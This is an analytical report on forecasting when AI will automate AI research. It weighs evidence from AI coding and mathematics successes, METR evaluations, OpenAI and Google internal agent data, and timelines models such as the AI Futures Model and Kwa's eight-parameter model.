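Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a full year. Even that could be optimistic. The article describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years because the original program keeps changing during the rewrite.

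One engineer supervised Claude through the port, which took 11 days. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, roughly what one experienced American software engineer earns in a year. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June. Hardly anyone noticed the change, as developers hope with a rewrite, though the tool now starts 10% faster on Linux.

Several conditions were unusually favourable. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic had bought Bun and that he used a version of Claude not yet available to the public. The old program was an exact specification of the new one. Its tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the agents could run them unchanged on the Rust code and see at once what they had broken. Most year-long software projects start without a finished version to copy or a complete set of tests.

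### Failed attempts and automatic checks

To estimate how often AI succeeds, a forecaster needs to know how many problems it was tried on. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a rare case in which researchers reported this. They tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better solutions, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases (34%), equalled it in 36 and fell short in eight. Someone who heard only about the improvements could not calculate that success rate. One of the researchers said that an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

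AI also looks stronger when people choose problems after seeing which ones it can solve. This is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, calls it the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Fermat's Last Theorem was also set in advance as a target. According to *FLT*, a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, it was the last unfinished item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to translate into computer-readable form. But naming a problem in advance doesn't show how many attempts failed.

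Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a near-certain result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so extra attempts help less than this calculation implies.

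Heavy search of this kind also requires a way to recognize a successful attempt. Lean can easily pick out one valid proof from 300 candidates. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The system has solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős. If 300 agents propose business strategies, a company can't test them all, so the one good proposal may be of no use. Software tests fall between these extremes, because a program can pass every test and still contain bugs.

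### Greenblatt's update from 15% to just under 30%

In April 2026, before any of these three cases, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His new estimate was perhaps 26% on a strict definition, under which dismissing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. The rise to just under 30% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of a little over two.

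His main reason, set out in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), was how well AI did on very large software tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas. He estimated that publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on these tasks. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected only four times.

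Greenblatt attributes the gap to how the AI can work. It writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until the budget runs out. A bad decision usually does no lasting harm, because a later test exposes it. Easy checking helps both when a company trains the model and when the model does the task. He says he hadn't properly allowed for this combination.

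He tried this himself on two software projects that he estimated would take people three to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, and occasionally had to remind the system of its priorities or tell it to keep going. It completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to matching or beating a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

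These results affected his forecast in several ways. Recent models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. Time horizons on easily checked tasks seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, as they should once a model can recover from most of its mistakes. This had begun earlier than he expected. Such models might also speed up AI research directly. He also expected larger training runs and better scaffolding to produce further gains in 2026.

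Greenblatt didn't raise his estimate further, mainly because little of AI research consists of tasks like these. Building an internal tool or an efficient version of a fully specified experiment is often such a task. But testing a new training method may require an expensive run, and someone has to choose which methods are worth testing and interpret the results. If AI sped up only the easily checked work, the rest would soon limit a company's progress.

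Greenblatt's own tests supported this. On a difficult AI research task, the system made about as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to just over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding promising ideas. He thinks this kind of judgement depends heavily on pretraining and improves more slowly than AI's other abilities. At the pace he saw then, AI that could use expensive computing resources as well as top experts was at least several years away.

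The later Bun and Fermat cases closely match the tasks he described, so they mostly confirm what he already believed. The Riemann proof required new ideas as well as easily checked work. It gives anyone who doubted that AI could contribute such ideas reason to raise their estimate, although Alpöge supplied the starting point. The proof is much weaker evidence about the cost of experiments, because checking a proof costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to test a training method at full scale.

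### Does early success in mathematics bring other dates forward?

Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later. Mowshowitz reports that the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement. He cautions that many participants don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Claude put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Anthropic's agents also underestimated their own speed while working on Fermat. One morning their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and they finished it that evening.

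Within a week of the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but considers the rise an overreaction. The two problems are at least similar in that a computer can check a proof of either one. Expecting similar progress in management or scientific judgement requires the further assumption that AI's success will extend to work that can't be checked this way.

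Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at AI research. Greenblatt's argument implies a narrower range, because a test can be possible in principle but too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that automating AI research by 2029 requires both excellent performance on checkable work and good research judgement. If they give the first a 50% chance, and the second a 40% chance if the first is met, their forecast is 20%. If the Riemann proof raises the first probability to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the forecast rises to 36%, and further success on checkable work can raise it to at most 40%.

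Whether the second probability should also rise depends on why forecasters were wrong. If they underestimated AI in general, their dates for other abilities are probably too late as well. If they underestimated only how much it helps when answers are easy to check, those dates may be about right. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for software was also too slow, but that fits either explanation, because most of the software tasks AI has mastered are easy to check.

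## Work whose success is hard to check

A computer can check whether an AI's proof is valid, but not whether a research direction is promising or a business plan is sound. The people AGI would replace spend much of their working day making judgements like these. How soon AI can make them well depends on how far its gains in programming and mathematics carry over to such work.

### What reinforcement learning needs

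Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. Suppose a model tries each of 10,000 problems 100 times, for a total of a million attempts. A program that takes ten seconds per attempt can score them all in under three hours on 1,000 machines, while an expert who takes half an hour per attempt would need about 250 working years.

The scores also have to be accurate, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the grader approves every success but also 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader approves ten successes and about 50 failures, so training mostly strengthens behaviour that doesn't work. A proof checker almost never approves a failed attempt, but a person skimming research proposals easily could. Some results also arrive too late to be much use. A company may wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction,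 and by then many other things have affected the outcome.

Even in mathematics, checking is automatic only when somebody writes the argument in a form a computer can read. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated results on 6 October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

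A developer could use another model as the grader. METR's *Research Update* (2025) treats whether this works as an important open question, because if models can judge messy work reliably, developers can train on it much as they train on code.

The same METR study measured how much automatic tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. About 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see. METR then read 15 of the submissions and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took.

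The sample was small, the projects had unusually strict standards, and the model is long out of date. METR also noticed that the model made partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggested that these skills might be improving as fast as the ability to write working code, but from a lower starting point. If so, hard-to-check work follows the same trend with a delay, and a forecaster mainly needs to know how long the delay is.

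### METR's judgement tasks

By 2026 METR was also testing models on work that no program can score. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had completed some software tasks that no public model had managed before, but that on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, an open-ended task in which the model does research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a conceptual reasoning dataset.

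The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that require the kind of judgement used in AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

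Both descriptions can be true only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. For example, a proposed test might be sound enough to run but not answer any question METR cares about. Someone who heard only that every design was useless would not know that the designs had improved a good deal in a year.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for training as well as research, because a model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one is a poor grader of work that has no tests. The correct ratings probably came from people, though, in which case a model whose ratings differed for good reasons would score lower.

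Neither task yields a doubling time, because the ratings "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank the models without measuring the gap between them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks, and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Progress on the hard-to-score tasks could therefore be lagging by a constant or a growing amount. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

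### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

Companies also get evidence from using their own models every day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated research intern. OpenAI used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

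Two months later, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, the report estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

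OpenAI says the intern can handle several days' work under direction. A 35% success rate on a day's work looks low by comparison, but the November figures exclude any task in which a person had to help. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. That mix changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to give the agents.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% with agents can match a full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. An agent's workday would then be worth only about an eighth of a researcher's. However,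 the survey question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. One researcher said they had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

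Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of its newest models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

### Is real work 33 times harder?

Naam used the two companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He converted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the models the companies used into METR time horizons, then compared these with the horizons on the companies' own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 110.

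He also gives larger ratios of 133 and 177, based on a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. In November, METR measured a horizon of about that length, but only at 50% success, so the smaller ratios are fairer. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

OpenAI's success rates provide a rough check on this. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the middle of the two ranges of task length, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

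| 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes, even though both success rates are well below 80% and the curve has to extend a long way. The gap is much smaller at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

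The gap is wider at 80% because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, which means agents also fail many short tasks. Some of those failures may not be due to a lack of ability, since an agent may lack access to a file or a researcher may ask for something impossible. METR tries to remove such problems from its tasks, but nobody removes them from a researcher's requests. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison.

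If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible to complete as written, the 80% horizon in October would be about 34 minutes on the remaining tasks instead of 16, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink by about half. Between March and October, the 80% horizon would have been doubling every seven months instead of every 19. The uncorrected figures support Naam's finding that the gap is widening, but that finding depends heavily on how many of the tasks were possible.

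OpenAI's and METR's human hours may not be comparable either. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take its researchers, who presumably know their own projects. METR's times come mostly from newcomers, who took five to 18 times as long as METR's own staff in a comparison of five tasks. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, 2 hours 13 minutes of a researcher's time would equal 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. That range includes METR's 27 hours, so the gap at 50% success could disappear. But five tasks is a small sample, and nobody knows whether the ratio holds for AI research.

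The benchmark horizons in this comparison are uncertain too. A reanalysis of METR's data put the error in its 80% horizons at about tenfold, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could change any horizon by a factor of 2.3. Naam estimates horizons from an index, which adds a further step.

There is almost certainly some gap between how models perform on METR's original suite and on real work. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks employees assign than on that suite, according to Newsroom America. But the data are consistent with a gap of anywhere from a few times to about 40 times at 80% success, and only the top of that range supports Naam's view that the charts are useless as a guide to real work.

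### Occasional errors

Agents may also fail short tasks because they are unreliable. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors come at random, it will get only about 86% of the questions right five times in a row. If it always fails the same 3%, it will be right every time on the other 97%. A benchmark that allows one try per question would give the model the same score in both cases.

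Real models fall somewhere in between. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same METR software task usually, but not always, had the same outcome.

Occasional errors are far more damaging in work that can't be checked. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. If a test catches each mistake and the model gets one independent retry at each failed step, the chance rises to 98%. Coding agents often have such tests, but an agent drafting a research plan usually doesn't, so its mistakes remain in the plan until a person notices them.

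### How long a gap delays a date

Even a large gap delays a fast trend only modestly if it stays constant. A 33-fold gap is five doublings:

log₂(33) ≈ 5.0  and  5.0 × 3.6 months ≈ 18 months

For Google's 41-fold gap, the delay is 19 months. A forecaster who accepted Naam's ratios in full, but expected AI to improve as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, would therefore make an 80% date about a year and a half later. This is the usual reply to evidence that AI struggles outside benchmarks, and it is a good one as long as both horizons double at the same rate.

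If AI improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the gap between the two widens, and the delay is longer for more distant targets. This table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI, which imply an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on real work and 6.6 hours on benchmarks.

| Doubling time on real work | Time to reach 6.6 hours | Time to reach one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 2.9 years |
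| 5 months | 25 months | 4 years |
| 7 months | 35 months | 5.7 years |
| 19 months | 8 years | 15 years |

OpenAI's success rates imply that the 50% horizon doubles every five months and that the 80% horizon, before any correction for impossible tasks, doubles every 19 months. Both estimates come from only two points in time. The choice between them makes a difference of more than ten years to when an agent could reliably do a month of a researcher's work, whereas removing the 33-fold gap would bring that date forward by only 18 months at the faster of METR's rates. Forecasters would therefore learn more from another year of OpenAI's data than from continuing to argue about the size of the gap.

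They also have to decide whether an 80% success rate on unsupervised tasks is the right standard. A company can get a lot of research out of agents that fail often if its staff can spot the failures with little effort. Replacing the staff requires much higher reliability, because nobody would be left to catch the mistakes.

### Can models learn on the job?

Some sceptics think the trend will stop short of AGI because models lack an ability that no amount of training with current methods provides. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that this ability is learning from experience. People learn the particular methods of a workplace on the job, without needing a specially built course for each piece of software.

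Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for this because image classification was a textbook problem. Patel thinks the researcher missed the difficulty, which is that the biologist does many such small tasks, and they change from day to day and differ between labs. A developer could build a training pipeline for that lab's slides, but building one for each task would cost more than it saved.

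Patel sees support for this in AI companies' spending on training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they aren't. One objection is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

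He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AGI to arrive within one or two decades. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that AI companies earned a tiny fraction of what knowledge workers are paid, but their revenue then grew fast enough in 2026 to surprise forecasters such as Wiblin.

Patel also found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. The year's mathematical results weaken his case, since models contributed new ideas to famous problems without learning on the job in his sense. However, a computer could check those answers. A new method for learning from experience could in principle be checked by putting a model in an unfamiliar job for a month and seeing how it performs, but an AI can't run thousands of month-long tests as easily as it can try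 proofs.

A different reply, in a comment under the essay, is that AI could speed up research even without the missing ability. If AI did nearly all the coding and much of the analysis of experiments, a problem that would take 5 to 15 years to solve at today's pace might take one to three. That implies roughly a fivefold speedup. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about a twofold speedup on well-specified tasks, and at that rate a ten-year problem would still take five years.

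The same comment suggests that a company's agents could learn collectively even if each one learns slowly. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to master a job, but with tens of thousands of copies at work they could still master it sooner. This works for jobs that many copies can do at once. The comment's counterexample is winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. Choosing the direction of a large research programme is a milder case of the same problem, because a company does it only a few times a year and the outcome takes months to appear.

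### Slow adoption or missing ability?

Even very capable AI might change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to affect the economy and society, because people and organizations change slowly. They also distinguish high benchmark scores from practical usefulness, since a model may pass the bar exam but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They doubt that AI will suddenly become superintelligent. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

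Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation for AI's limited use. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly. A true AGI should fit in even more easily, since it could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy would know how the next would perform. Patel concludes that companies haven't replaced their staff because the models aren't good enough yet.

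AI companies are a useful test case because they face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. OpenAI's researchers have early access to the best models, know how to use them and spend heavily on them. Yet their agents fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Reluctance to adopt AI can't explain that, so Patel's explanation fits better, at least within OpenAI.

Outside these companies, both explanations can be true. A hospital may need a regulator's approval, new insurance terms and retrained staff before it can use a model that already performs well enough. Delays like these hardly affect when an Automated Coder arrives, but they could postpone transformative AI by years, because it requires change in many organizations, and most of them adopt new technology far more slowly than OpenAI does.

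## Models that turn the evidence into dates

Two forecasters can agree on every measurement of AI ability and still predict different dates, because they have to guess how the trends will change. Growth in chips will probably slow around the end of the decade, which would delay any milestone AI hasn't reached by then. But AI may speed up AI research, which would make milestones arrive sooner. Some forecasters put these guesses into a computer model, which calculates their combined effect and lets other people change one guess to see how far the date moves.

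The most detailed public model is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The project based the model's parameters on data where it could and used intuitive guesses for the rest, and it warns against trusting the model completely.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model first needs an estimate of the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The original version based this on METR's time horizons, converting their trend over release dates into a trend over effective compute. The forecaster then chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need and extended the trend to that point. For example, if horizons double with every 2.5-fold rise in effective compute and the Automated Coder is eight doublings away, it requires about 1,500 times today's effective compute.

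The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows. At each level of effective compute, AI automates a share of coding. The combined coding labour of humans and AI, along with the available chips, determines how many experiments a company can run. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so let AI automate more of the coding.

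A dwindling supply of easy ideas and a limited number of chips for experiments slow this loop down. Since August 2026, the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI system before an improved algorithm has any effect.

Once AI does all the coding, further automation has to come from research taste. The simulation reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's. Progress may then accelerate sharply or fizzle out, depending on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings in December, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of his simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

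In August the group added a second way to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on coding uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain it with a simpler model that has only three settings. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

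Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and would take 21 months, until May 2028. His main evidence for the growth rate was a series of surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That took uplift minus 1 from 0.25 to 3, about three and a half doublings. He chose a slower rate than this implies, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

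The needed uplift matters much less here than the needed horizon does in the original method. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, delays the date by only about four months. The other two guesses matter more, as this table shows for an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20:

| Doubling time | Uplift now 1.5 | Uplift now 2 | Uplift now 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | February 2028 | November 2027 | July 2027 |
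| 5 months | October 2028 | May 2028 | December 2027 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | February 2029 | July 2028 |

If a forecaster thought all nine combinations equally likely, the table would be a crude probability distribution with a median of May 2028. The full model produces its distributions in a similar way, but it has many more settings, and the forecaster gives a range of values for each. In a process called Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws a value from every range, runs the model, records the date and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of dates reflects uncertainty about the settings but leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong, so the authors adjust the result by judgement.

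### What moved the dates

Correcting a model's equations can change its forecast as much as a year of new data. When the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with this one, the date for full coding automation under Lifland's median settings moved about five years later. About two of those years came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone. The old model ignored that ideas get harder to find, so an AI that doubled researchers' output would double the pace of software progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before full coding automation. According to the AI Futures Project, such changes to the model shifted its authors' views more than new evidence about AI did.

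The April 2026 revision came mainly from new evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, and METR's new task suite showed faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

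In August the group began using uplift and revenue, as well as time horizons, to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. For the revenue method, it related the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which took about a year. The group then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Here too it had to depart from the trend. It expected revenue growth to slow, so it used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

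Each author gave the three methods different weights and then adjusted the combined result. Their forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

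METR's assessment of Anthropic followed less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the fastest progress of the three, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They responded by filtering the model. They kept its equations and ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. They also tried several simpler calculations, most of which extend a recent trend without letting automation accelerate it further:

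| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | some time in 2027 |

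The research-taste method gives its later or earlier date depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. The method based on index points gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can set off runaway progress.

All the authors' median dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher now fell between May and November 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

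The February date deserves the least weight. It depends on treating 1.7 as a measured value, but if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up implies that AI's part was anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the predicted dates later, because it implied that the speed-up had been growing more slowly than in most of the simulations kept before.

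Filtering also assumes that the model's equations are right, and the surprise was a reason to doubt them. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the equations, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the equations were right and a 30% chance if they were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence should fall to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their final medians are all later than the filtered model's, so they seem to have discounted that model somewhat.

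### METR's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's February research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, criticizes the AI Futures Model as too complicated. That model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

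The forecast date can move by years depending on whether doublings are assumed to get faster or slower. Suppose the horizon is five hours, the next doubling takes four months, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year. The wait is 26 months if each later doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and 47 months if each takes 8% more. If the required horizon is instead 100 working years, the waits are three years and more than nine years. It is hard to tell an 8% decrease from an 8% increase with only two or three years of data.

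Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons. It follows software efficiency *S*, which measures how much better algorithms have become, and *f*, the share of AI research that AI can automate:

growth of *S* per year = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*C* × *S*) − log *E*))

*L* is human labour and *C* is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. In the second equation, *C* × *S* is effective compute, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The automation speed *v* determines how much more effective compute it takes to automate the rest.

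The middle of Kwa's ranges gives a similar date with a much shorter calculation. He assumed that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026. Going from 37.5% to 99% at the middle value of *v* takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year:

log(2,000,000) ÷ log(13) ≈ 5.7 years

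That gives a date of autumn 2031. The full model has a later median, in 2032, because growth in both software and compute eventually slows. But the date depends heavily on *v*. At the ends of Kwa's range for *v*, the short calculation gives about the beginning of 2029 and spring 2034. In the full model, too, *v* and β had the largest effects on the date.

Kwa deliberately chose assumptions that delay the date. He assumed that AI never automates all of the research, that automated tasks can't substitute for those that remain, and that time horizons grow no faster than exponentially. Even so, in most simulations research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

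That conclusion is stronger than the inputs support. Kwa built and described the model in about 15 hours, and took his ranges from other timelines models and from asking around. His compute projection after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. He also couldn't test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model drops the most questionable parameter and still gives a date in the early 2030s, but it relies on many of the same guesses about compute and automation as other models.

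Unlike the previous two models, *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, includes the effect of AI on the wider economy. In it, investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates work, and automation raises economic output, which pays for more investment. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. GATE assumes that a benevolent planner sets investment to maximize people's consumption over time, but competing companies may invest differently.

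### When several methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave roughly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had set the parameters without calculating what dates they would produce, and he took the methods' agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They use the same projections of chips, researchers and algorithmic progress, so if chip supply grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. One person also chose the required horizon, the growth rate of uplift and the required revenue. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had looked at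 the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

Statisticians can calculate how much agreement is worth when errors are shared. If *n* methods each have a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

typical error of the average = *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *n*)

Averaging three independent methods, each with a typical error of two years, would reduce the typical error to 1.2 years. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would have a typical error of 1.9 years, hardly better than using one method. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high.

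The November methods overlap even more. Most of them depend on Anthropic's recent progress or on what its staff reported about their own work. If Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, or if its staff exaggerated, several of the dates would move later, so the five simple methods are not five independent confirmations of 2027. Evidence from other companies is a better check, and the success rates on real work that Naam used, which came from OpenAI and Google, point to slower progress.

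### Forecasts that stay late or wide

Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that nobody should be confident in an early or a late date. He thinks too many intelligent, well-informed people disagree for anyone to justify a narrow range. A forecaster who gave one would have to think it very unlikely that people with the opposite view were seeing things more clearly. Ord adds that the most prominent forecasters give wide ranges themselves.

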